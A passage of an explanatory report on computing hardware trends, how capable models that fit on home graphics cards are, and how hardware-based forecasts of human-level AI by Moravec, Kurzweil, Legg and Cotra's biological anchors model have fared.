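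Another technique generates more than one token each time the parameters are read. *Open-Source Speed Demon* explains how NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super drafts several tokens ahead, then checks them in one pass and keeps those that match its predictions. If it kept three tokens per pass on average, the limit of 119 tokens a second would rise to almost 360. Checking the drafts takes extra arithmetic, but a home card has computing power to spare. NVIDIA also trained this model in 4-bit precision from the start, so it learned to work with coarse numbers. Most developers reduce the precision after training, which can make a model less accurate.

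### The largest model that fits on one card

A card needs memory for more than a model's parameters. Epoch AI adds up three parts:

memory = parameters + stored results for earlier tokens + overhead

The stored results save the model from reprocessing the whole text for every new token. Epoch AI allows 6.6 gigabytes for the results from a text of about 8,000 tokens and another 2 gigabytes for the software. (Its gigabytes are about 7 percent larger than ordinary ones.) It assumes 0.54 bytes per parameter, slightly more than 4 bits. On these assumptions, the largest model that fits has about 27 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 and 40 billion on an RTX 5090.

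Actual 4-bit files can be somewhat larger because they keep some parts of a model at higher precision. In *Qwen3.6-27B*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) gives that model's size as 55.6 gigabytes in full and 16.8 gigabytes in the 4-bit version he tried, which is nearly 5 bits per parameter.

A model stores results for each token it processes, and for long texts these can take up as much memory as the model itself. Epoch AI says reasoning models' answers can average 20,000 tokens. At that length, the stored results take up about 15 gigabytes, which leaves room on an RTX 5090 for only about 25 billion parameters. Newer designs store less for each token, leaving room for more parameters.

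### How far home models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. It fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time and measured the average distance between the lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a mix of tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
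| GPQA Diamond (science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people choose between two answers) | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75 percent that OpenAI's o1 scored seven months earlier. Epoch AI warns that the lag in everyday use may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. The longer lag on LM Arena, where users write their own questions, is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Home models were improving faster than frontier models on LM Arena, at 125 points a year compared with 80.

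More recent results give lags in roughly the same range. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba released in February 2026, scores 144, according to Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*. Its roughly 35 billion parameters would fit on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits. A Google model from April 2026, probably Gemma 4 31B, has the same score. The frontier passed 144 in March 2025, according to Epoch AI, so both models were about a year behind, though each score is uncertain by a few points.

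Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, was probably closer to the frontier. Willison (2026) reported that it scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point below the much larger GLM-5.2. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a GitHub analysis by yaroslavvb (2026), had matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Qwen3.8 27B therefore trailed the frontier by a little over five months on this index. The estimate is rough because it relies on scores from different dates.

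### Many open-weight models are too large for a home computer

Some open-weight models are too large for a home computer to run, even though anyone can download their parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2's 753 billion parameters take up 377 gigabytes, which would require the memory of 12 RTX 5090s. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters and would require 27 of the cards.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. In this estimate, a model has caught up if its score is not clearly lower than the earlier frontier model's. If its score must be higher, the lag is six months. Even six months may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not release all their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports lags of six to seven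 months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

These figures set a lower limit for home models, since a model that fits on one card can't be better than the best open-weight model of any size. The gap between the best home model and the best open-weight models can be small. When it came out, Qwen3.8 27B was one point behind both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are about 28 and 63 times larger.

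Ahmad Osman predicted in a 2026 talk that an RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027 (summarised in AI Engineer, 2026). By August 2026, Qwen3.8 27B nearly matched GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. Small models may take longer to match GLM-5.2 at everything, because they are particularly weak in factual knowledge.

### What home models can do in late 2026

Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B score highest among models with 4 to 40 billion parameters on Artificial Analysis' general measure of capability. Qwen3.8 27B can work with text, images and video, write and debug code, and reason through problems before answering. It accepts up to about 256,000 tokens at once, though a home graphics card may not have enough memory for an input that long.

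Models that run on home computers are good at science questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 27B scored 86 percent on GPQA Diamond in early 2026, about the same as GPT-5 in August 2025. But Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B were far behind GPT-5 on a test of factual knowledge. Small models have fewer parameters to store facts in, so they benefit more from access to a search engine.

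A home model is often enough for short questions. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compared local models, which run on a user's own machine, with frontier models on single questions from ordinary chat and reasoning. The local models' answers were at least as good 71.3 percent of the time in 2025, up from 23.2 percent in 2023. The remaining questions are likely to include many of the hardest ones, and the study did not test work that takes many steps.

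Longer tasks are harder. Artificial Analysis gives Qwen3.8 27B a score of 20 on a later, more difficult version of its index, compared with a median of 11 for comparable models. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports an average of 28.8 minutes per task on online services that write 64 tokens a second, which implies about 110,000 tokens of output per task. An RTX 5090 could take a similar time, because a single user doesn't have to share it.

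In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six AI models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its staff. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

Most households would have to use smaller models than these. A card with 8 gigabytes of memory, a common size among gamers, can hold a model with about 7 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, if the text is fairly short. K2 Horizon 7B, the best model of that size on Artificial Analysis' list, scores 263 on the list's general measure. Qwen3.8 27B scores 303, or about 263 when it answers without reasoning first.

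## How does hardware inertia enter an estimate of when human-level AI arrives?

Hardware inertia lets a forecaster estimate how much computing a dollar will buy in ten or twenty years. To turn that into a date for human-level AI, the forecaster must also know how much computing such an AI needs, and estimates of that differ by factors of thousands. When computing power grew mainly because it became cheaper, an error that large could move the date by decades. Now that spending is also growing fast, the same error could move it by several years, but spending has much less inertia than hardware.

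### Why hardware keeps improving

Chip companies decide what to sell years in advance, because a new processor takes several years to design, often for a manufacturing process that is still in development. For a long time the industry also published a roadmap of the transistor sizes it expected to reach over the next 15 years, so that suppliers of equipment and materials could prepare. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) wrote that the optimism of the latest edition amazed him. Supercomputer makers also plan ahead. According to *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, IBM was discussing in 2009 how to build a machine capable of 10^18 FLOP/s by 2019, using technology from a 20-petaflop machine then due in a little over a year.

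Chip production is hard to slow down because a modern factory takes years to build and costs billions of dollars before it sells anything. If a factory costs $20 billion and will be out of date in five years, it loses $4 billion of its value every year whether it runs or not. In a slump, its owner usually does better to keep making chips and sell them for anything above the cost of materials, power and labour.

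For decades, most of the money for developing faster processors came from buyers with no interest in AI. Bayesian Investor's *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) estimates that processor shipments grew roughly 15 percent a year between 1995 and 2010, when people bought computers mainly for office work, games and the internet. As manufacturers make more of a product, they find cheaper ways to make it, a pattern called the experience curve. The blogger expected this process to cut the cost of AI hardware about tenfold per decade until after 2030.

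Some parts of a computer improve more slowly than others. A commenter on *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* estimates that memory per dollar has grown about 18 percent a year since 2010. Computing per dollar would grow 32 percent a year if it doubled every two and a half years. Over 20 years, these rates would multiply memory per dollar by 27 and computing per dollar by 256. A forecast that counts only FLOP/s would leave out this growing gap, even though memory is already the tighter limit for storing a brain's synapses.

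### The hardware argument

Several forecasters have added a guess about software to the hardware trend. Sandberg gave this version of their argument:

1. If Moore's law continues, processors as powerful as a human brain will be cheap by, say, 2040.
2. Once they are cheap, somebody will build human-level AI in 30 years or less.
3. That AI will set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly develop better AI systems.
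4. An intelligence explosion will therefore happen by 2070.

Sandberg attributed variants of this argument to Moravec, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and the technology writer James Martin. He was testing it rather than endorsing it. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), which he wrote with the researcher Carl Shulman, gives a version in which the software takes only two decades and human-level AI arrives before 2060. The hardware part is much the same in both versions. The final dates differ by ten years because the guesses about software differ, and no trend supports either guess.

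Sandberg found the claim about hardware "pretty plausible". But even if prices fall steadily, the date when brain-level hardware becomes cheap depends on how much computing the brain does. Bayesian Investor used estimates from 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP/s, which he calculated would have cost between $1,000 and $1 billion an hour in 2015. He expected large organisations to wait until the price of human-level AI fell to between $100,000 and $1 million an hour. The hardware had already been affordable for more than a decade by 2015 if the lowest estimate is right, but if the highest is right, the price still had to fall 10,000-fold to reach $100,000, which could take until 2063 if each tenfold drop took 12 years.

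Critics have mostly attacked the claim that software will follow hardware within a stated time. Sandberg names the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher David Chalmers, who all pointed out that having powerful hardware does not mean knowing how to run an AI on it.

### Does more computing make the software easier to find?

Legg gave two reasons why hardware inertia affects an estimate of when human-level AI arrives. Researchers can use the extra computing power to search for algorithms, and the algorithms they find don't have to be as efficient.

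For the search, he cited a paper in which graphics cards trained large deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, around 100 times as fast as ordinary processors. At that speed, a 100-day experiment would take one day, and a researcher could use the result to plan another the next day.

Inefficient algorithms delay human-level AI, but researchers don't have to match the brain's efficiency before they can build it, because faster hardware can make up the difference. If the first workable program needs 1,000 times as much computing as a brain, hardware has to double ten more times. At one doubling every two to two and a half years, this takes 20 to 25 years.

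Later evidence supports Legg on the search. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, researchers at the University of Chicago report that the largest algorithmic advances took a lot of computing to develop and test, so their inventors could not simply find them on small models and scale them up. Bayesian Investor cites the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's list of what had held the field back. Hinton thought that computers had been millions of times too slow and labelled datasets thousands of times too small. He also blamed two mistakes in how researchers had designed and set up their networks, at least one of which was the kind that experiments that use little computing can uncover.

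Sandberg and Shulman were more doubtful. They found that better hardware had clearly helped with chess, computer vision and text processing, but better software often produced bigger jumps. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, yet AI had not improved nearly as much. They suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that had to be done one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten.

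The AI boom has weakened their historical evidence. If neural networks work well only above a certain scale, decades of hardware growth could produce little visible progress and then a great deal. But their point about research that must happen in sequence still applies, because faster computers do not shorten every step.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since around 2000, thinks brain estimates are no use for dating AI at all. In 2021 he published an imagined debate with Moravec and later forecasters. He argued that the date depends on three things:

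- how much computing is available, which forecasters can plot on a graph
- how much researchers know about building AI, which nobody can measure well
- how much computing an AI needs at each level of knowledge, which is almost completely unknown

The amount of computing needed for human-level AI falls as researchers learn more, while the amount available grows. Yudkowsky agrees that the supply will eventually meet the requirement, but a forecaster cannot tell when from a graph of the supply alone.

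In his view, knowing how much computing the brain does would not fill the gap, because an AI would use computing very differently. He draws a comparison with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People can see that this prediction is absurd because they know roughly how brains and chips use energy, but they know much less about how either would use computing to think.

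Yudkowsky also doubts that a steady rate can describe progress in algorithms. If better algorithms halve the computing required every two to three years, the methods of 2006 should have reached professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times as much computing as AlphaGo used. AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat a top professional in 2016. He finds this implausible because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train networks with several layers.

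This is a strong argument against taking brain-level hardware as the moment when AI arrives, but a weaker one against using the brain as one rough guide among several. A forecaster can assign probabilities to an unknown requirement, and evolution built a general intelligence with a certain amount of computing, which is some evidence about what is possible. The approach also works better over short periods when methods change little. In 2006 nobody could have measured progress towards AlphaGo this way, but since 2020 developers have mostly improved and enlarged the same basic kind of network.

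### If software is the bottleneck, AI arrives later and more suddenly

A hardware overhang exists when, by the time someone finds the software for an AI system, far more computing power is available than the system needs. Shulman and Sandberg used this idea to show that uncertainty about software affects the speed of change as well as the date human-level AI arrives.

If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford to run it. It will occupy one of the world's largest computers, leaving little computing power for more copies. At first, an intelligence explosion could then proceed only about as fast as hardware improves.

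If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. Suppose they find those ideas 20 years after brain-level hardware becomes affordable. If price-performance doubles every two years, the same money will then buy 1,024 times as much computing. A project with the original budget for one AI can almost immediately run about a thousand copies, or fewer copies that think faster.

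Anyone pessimistic about software therefore has reason to expect a later but more sudden change. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a change that was both late and gradual. He considered a sudden change more dangerous because most societies would be unprepared, and the first group to succeed would have a large advantage and a strong incentive to neglect safety. He and Shulman considered deliberately slowing Moore's law to keep the overhang small, but doubted that anyone would want to.

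Chess is a measurable example. In 2020 Michael Hippke tested how well modern chess programs would play with the computing power of older machines. He estimated that Stockfish, a leading free program, running on an ordinary desktop processor from 1994, could match IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov three years later.

His measurements also allow a comparison with Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995. A version of Stockfish from about two decades later would have needed roughly a fiftieth of the computing to play as well. At one doubling every two years, hardware takes about 11 years to improve fiftyfold, so the computers of 1984 were fast enough to win the 1995 championship if anybody had known how to write the program. Nobody could have measured this overhang in 1995, because measuring it requires the better program.

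The comparison also works poorly in the other direction. No practical amount of computing would make a 1995 program play as well as one from 2015, even though hardware contributed more than software to reaching the 1995 standard cheaply. This fits Yudkowsky's doubts about Go.

Modern AI complicates the link between early arrival and gradual change, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. Suppose a developer trains a human-level model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as Grok 4, over 100 days. The computers must sustain about 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If the finished model needs 10^15 FLOP/s to run, the central estimate for a brain, the same computers could do enough arithmetic to run about 58,000 copies at once. Memory limits would reduce this number, perhaps greatly. Even so, an AI that arrives as soon as somebody can afford to train it could come with a large overhang.

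### The biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy is the most detailed attempt to turn the hardware argument into a forecast. It estimates when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, which Cotra defines by its effects rather than its abilities. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she describes it as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution. Specifically, it would make economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles about every two and a half years instead of every 25.

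*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg started from the number of operations a brain performs each second. That figure would be enough if the program already existed. Cotra assumed that developers would have to train a neural network rather than write the program by hand, so the main requirement would be enough computing to train the network, not to run it. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes her method as estimating the brain's computing first, then working out how much training a network of that size would take.

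She used six estimates, or anchors, for the training compute required and gave each a weight:

- One assumes as much computing as a human brain performs while growing up, with an allowance for less efficient learning.
- Three assume a neural network somewhat larger than a brain, trained on short, medium or long tasks. Longer tasks cost more because each attempt takes longer.
- One assumes a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.
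- One assumes as much computing as all animal brains have performed over the course of evolution.

The model then compares what developers can afford with what they need:

affordable training compute = spending on one training run × FLOP per dollar

required training compute = requirement with 2020 methods ÷ improvement in algorithms since 2020

Transformative AI becomes possible when the amount of computation a buyer can afford reaches the amount required. The number of FLOP per dollar depends on hardware price-performance and on how long the buyer uses each chip.

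Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, writes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that training a network ten times the size of a brain on the hardest human tasks would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars in 2021. He adds that developers might eventually spend $1 trillion or more. To reach $1 trillion, the cost would have to fall a millionfold, which takes about 20 halvings. If cheaper hardware alone halved the cost every two and a half years, this would take 50 years. If better algorithms also halved it every two and a half years, it would take 25 years, and the cost would reach $1 trillion in 2046.

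Cotra's full model includes uncertainty about the requirement and gives a probability for each year. Karnofsky summarises the result as more than a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50 percent by 2055 and about 80 percent by 2100.

Karnofsky acknowledged that computing might not be the bottleneck, since developers also need good researchers and a way to let an AI attempt a task such as scientific research a huge number of times. But somebody might also find a far cheaper method than brute-force training. He thought this second possibility more likely, so he expected the model's estimate to be too late rather than too early. He also thought the model was more useful for setting limits on the date than for naming a year, which answers part of Yudkowsky's objection.

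### Which inputs proved wrong

Cotra's largest error was in estimating the speed of algorithmic progress, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Algorithmic progress here has the definition used in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*: a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or data.

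Alexander relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison, which used data and projections from Epoch AI. Crox was checking Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, but most of its inputs are similar to the original's.

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Crox, using Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | About 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
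| Both combined | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Dividing the combined figure by algorithmic progress gives 2.8. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computing, but didn't account for companies letting training runs last longer. Crox's 3.6 is lower than the fivefold growth that Epoch AI found for frontier language models since 2020, probably in part because the 3.6 includes projections for the next few years.

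The assumed growth rate can move the estimate by about a decade. Davidson assumed that AGI would take about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods, roughly 3 × 10^12 times as much as GPT-3 used. Starting from GPT-3's level in 2020, growth of 3.6 times a year would reach that amount in about 22 years, in 2042, while growth of 10.7 times a year would reach it in about 12, in 2032. The full models, in which growth rates change over time, give 2043 with Davidson's inputs and 2030 with Crox's.

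Cotra based her rate for algorithms mainly on one study by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She slowed this to a halving every two to three years, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on the broad abilities of a transformative AI. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input. Even a halving every 16 months is only a 1.7-fold improvement per year, so her adjustment was only part of the problem. Astral Codex Ten argues that matching AlexNet was easy and left little room for improvement, while progress at the frontier of AI was faster.

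Researchers still disagree about the rate of algorithmic progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a standard estimate of threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, but finds 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. The higher range measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls, and includes improvements made after the main training. Developers who are catching up can also learn from existing models, so this range probably exaggerates how fast algorithms help developers reach a new level.

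At least one error had the opposite effect. Cotra assumed that training data would have to grow with the size of a network to the power of 0.8, but DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that data should grow in proportion to size, as readers of her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* discussed. A network 1,000 times larger needs about 250 times as much data under the old rule and 1,000 times as much under the new one. This makes the training requirement four times higher, which at the growth rates above matters far less than the mistake about algorithms.

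### Was it one bad input or a bad method?

Alexander thinks the model was mostly sound. The weights on the six anchors made little difference, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, leaving the average close to the most plausible one. No new approach had replaced deep learning by early 2026, and AI had continued to improve in step with computing and algorithms.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply, rejects this defence. It accepts that multiplying rough guesses can work. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the typical error in the product is only about 4.6-fold. Averaging also helps when several methods measure the same thing. But the six anchors rest on different ideas about how an AI might come about, and averaging them doesn't help if those ideas have little to do with how developers will build one. The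 main example is the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms account for more than 90 percent of the computing.

The reply also argues that reasoning models are a new development. They use extra compute each time they run to reason at length before answering, which lets them improve without a matching increase in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used only about three times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used around 100 times as much as the one before. Alexander considers this a modest change that Cotra's model didn't measure. One reader of the reply adds that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can replace only a limited amount of training.

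This dispute affects how much to trust a corrected version of the model. If one input was wrong, better data will fix it. If computing for reasoning can partly replace computing for training, there is no fixed training requirement for the trends to reach, and the model needs another variable. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn made a more practical criticism that applies either way. He argued that the model gave too little weight to early dates because Cotra used single values for the rates at which computing became cheaper and algorithms improved. It gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

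### Faster growth makes the requirement matter less

An uncertain requirement leads to an uncertain date. The size of the effect depends on how fast computing grows:

spread in years = log(uncertainty factor) ÷ log(growth per year)

Plausible estimates for the brain range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a factor of 10,000. The table shows how many years a 10,000-fold increase takes at different rates.

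| What is growing | Rate | Spread of dates |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | Doubles every 2.5 years | 33 years |
| Price-performance | Doubles every 2 years | 27 years |
| Training compute, by Crox's figure | 3.6 times a year | 7 years |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times a year | 6 years |
| Training compute and algorithms combined | 10.7 times a year | 4 years |

Around 2010, a forecaster who assumed a fixed budget and falling hardware prices needed a good estimate of the brain's computing power, because an error of a factor of 10,000 moved the date by about 30 years. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate the same error moves the date by about six years. Forecasters who disagree widely about the brain can therefore arrive at similar dates if they expect this growth to continue.

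That condition now matters more than the brain estimate. Epoch AI found that AI chip performance per dollar rose about 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025. If training compute grows fivefold a year, cheaper computing explains only about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes mainly from developers spending more and training for longer.

### Does spending have the same inertia?

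Spending has some inertia, but it probably lasts a few years rather than decades. Companies have already started building data centres and signed contracts for chips and memory years in advance. These commitments make it likely that companies will add a lot of computing power, but don't ensure that the total will keep multiplying.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Three more years of fourfold growth would bring this to about $2.6 trillion a year, around 8 percent of current US GDP. One company is unlikely to spend that much unless AI is already producing enormous revenue, so this rate of growth will probably end within a few years.

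In a discussion below his review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander guessed that a collapse in AI investment would delay progress by only a year or two. He expected Google or another rich company to buy the data centres cheaply and hire the researchers, and NVIDIA to accept lower profits rather than stop selling chips.

A reader replied that the factories matter more. Without investment in new ones, chipmakers would keep producing chips at a roughly constant rate, so total computing power would still grow, but its growth rate would fall quickly. For example, if a year's production equaled all the computing already in use, the total would double in the first year, then grow by 50 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third.

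Buyers outside AI also contribute less to hardware inertia than they used to. Gamers and office workers once paid for better chips regardless of how AI was doing, but data centres now provide 93 percent of NVIDIA's revenue. If AI companies cut their spending, other buyers could not easily pay for factories on the same scale, and price-performance might improve more slowly too.

The effect on a forecast can be large. Suppose human-level AI takes between 10^27 and 10^31 FLOP to train, and the largest training run so far used 5 × 10^26. If training compute grew fivefold each year, developers would reach the bottom of this range in about five months and the top in about six years. But if spending stopped growing after three years, training runs would by then have reached about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, still 160 times too small for the highest requirement. If price-performance then doubled every two and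 a half years and algorithms did not improve, closing the gap would take another 18 years, putting the latest date 21 years away instead of six.

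## How have forecasts based on hardware turned out?

Forecasters were right to within about three years about when the fastest supercomputers would reach given speeds, but their record on how much computing power $1,000 would buy is mixed. No forecast of human-level AI has clearly come true, though most of the predicted dates have not yet passed.

### Legg's hardware forecasts

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg predicted that the fastest supercomputer would run at about 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020. His chart used LINPACK, a benchmark in which computers solve a large set of equations in double precision. The Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, uses the same benchmark. Its leader in November 2020 was Japan's Fugaku, with 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a little under half of Legg's prediction. Frontier, an American machine, reached 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s in June 2022.

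This was a good forecast for such a long period. The fastest machine of November 2009 ran at 1.76 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so Legg predicted about 570-fold growth in 11 years, and actual growth was about 250-fold. In June 2020 Fugaku also passed 10^18 FLOP/s on another benchmark, which does most of its arithmetic at lower precision.

Legg also thought supercomputers were heading towards 10^20 FLOP/s before 2030, even if progress slowed a bit after 2020. Progress has slowed much more than that. El Capitan, which led the November 2025 ranking, ran at 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, only 64 percent faster than Frontier three and a half years earlier. Reaching 10^20 by the end of 2029 would take a 55-fold increase in about four years, so this forecast will almost certainly fail if speed is measured in double precision.

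AI data centres have probably reached 10^20 FLOP/s already, but at lower precision. Lee estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, which works out to about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

In his London talk, Legg assumed that desktops would reach a petaflop by the early 2020s. In late 2022, a PC with two RTX 4090s had a single-precision peak of 165 teraflops, about a sixth of a petaflop. It passed a petaflop only at 8-bit precision. Like Legg's other two hardware forecasts, this one was more accurate for low-precision performance.

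### Legg's dates for human-level AI

In 2009, Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year for "roughly human level AGI" and 2028 as the mean of his forecast. He put a 90 percent chance on a date between 2018 and 2036. He set no test for when it had arrived, but predicted that sceptics would deny it when it did.

The year Legg considered most likely for AGI has passed. In September 2026 he called it premature to say AGI had arrived, despite claims by executives at NVIDIA and OpenAI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

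That doesn't refute the forecast as a whole. In 2011 Legg described it as a log-normal distribution, a curve with a longer tail on the late side. Such a curve with a peak in 2025 and a mean of 2028 has a little under half of its probability before the end of 2026, so Legg should have been only slightly surprised, if at all, to reach this point without AGI.

The verdict also depends on the definition of AGI. Legg now separates "minimal AGI", which can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which can do everything human minds can, including developing new scientific theories. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes his proposed test: a system must pass tests of all the typical tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must search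 for months without finding a weak point.

Other people use much looser standards. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that on 22 November 2026 Elon Musk declared, without naming a model, that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

In September Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028. He has since raised his estimate for AGI to 65 percent, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site. The change followed several scientific results. In one of them, an Anthropic mathematician used the company's AI model Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. By 27 November the proof had passed independent technical checks, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which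 offers a $1 million prize for solving the problem, had not officially accepted it.

At the end of 2011 Legg added a forecast that is easier to score. He expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language. It would learn nearly all of these abilities instead of having them programmed in, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

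By the end of 2019, researchers had separate programs with each of these abilities, but nobody had combined them. The closest match came in May 2022, when DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that could play video games, describe images, hold a conversation and control a robot arm. The forecast was therefore about two and a half years too early, or more if hearing is essential, since Gato did not process sound.

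### Shulman's challenge to the narrow range

Carl Shulman objected to Legg's 90 percent range in the comments on the 2009 post. He argued that other people with similar ability and knowledge gave very different dates, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong before he could be so confident.

Legg answered that very few people followed all three of neuroscience, AGI and the growth of computing. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted this was quite likely selection bias. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist who disagreed very strongly with the estimates. Legg hoped Tenenbaum was right, but thought cognitive science was unlikely to help anyone build AGI.

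Survey evidence supports Shulman. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* lists a poll of participants at a 2009 AGI conference, who were more optimistic than most AI researchers. Their median answers were 2040 for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI and 2075 for a 90 percent chance. Legg thought it would very probably arrive by 2036, four years before this already optimistic group's median date for a 50 percent chance.

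Legg himself gave a wider range in a 2011 interview, with a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. If AGI arrives in 2028, Legg's date will have been right, but that won't settle Shulman's objection, because one outcome can't show whether a range was the right width.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec made his first dated forecast in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, when he still estimated the brain's speed at 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. If one FLOP counts as one operation, both milestones came early. Virginia Tech built a 10-teraflop machine for about $5 million in 2003, and in 2017 a $699 graphics card, the GTX 1080 Ti, peaked at 11 teraflops.

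Hans Moravec later raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold. Grace quotes his forecast from the late 1990s that "computers suitable for humanlike robots will appear in the 2020s". His graph showed $1,000 machines matching the brain in about 2020. In 2008 he allowed another 20 or 30 years, and expected robot intelligence to surpass ours "well before 2050".

The original date looks more accurate than the revised one, at least for arithmetic. Grace converts Moravec's threshold to about 30 teraflops. In September 2020 NVIDIA launched the RTX 3080 at $699, with a single-precision peak of 29.8 teraflops. The launch also fits Hall's 2007 forecast of a $1,000 machine of this kind around 2020.

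Home computers are still far short of the hardware Moravec thought was needed to match a brain, which was 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second) and 100 terabytes of memory. A 16-core home processor that completes four instructions per clock cycle, at 5 billion cycles a second, reaches 320,000 MIPS, about one three-hundredth of his figure. The RTX 3080 has 10 gigabytes of memory. His hardware forecast was therefore right for graphics-card arithmetic but wrong for processor speed in MIPS and for memory. The deadline for his AI forecast is 2050.

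Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain around 2020, but he assumed a much faster brain, one that performs 10^16 calculations a second. NVIDIA's RTX 5080, released in January 2025 at $999, has a single-precision peak of 56 teraflops, about 1/180 of that speed. Even its advertised 4-bit peak is less than a fifth of what he required. If price-performance keeps doubling every two and a half years, a $1,000 card will reach his figure in single precision in about 2043.

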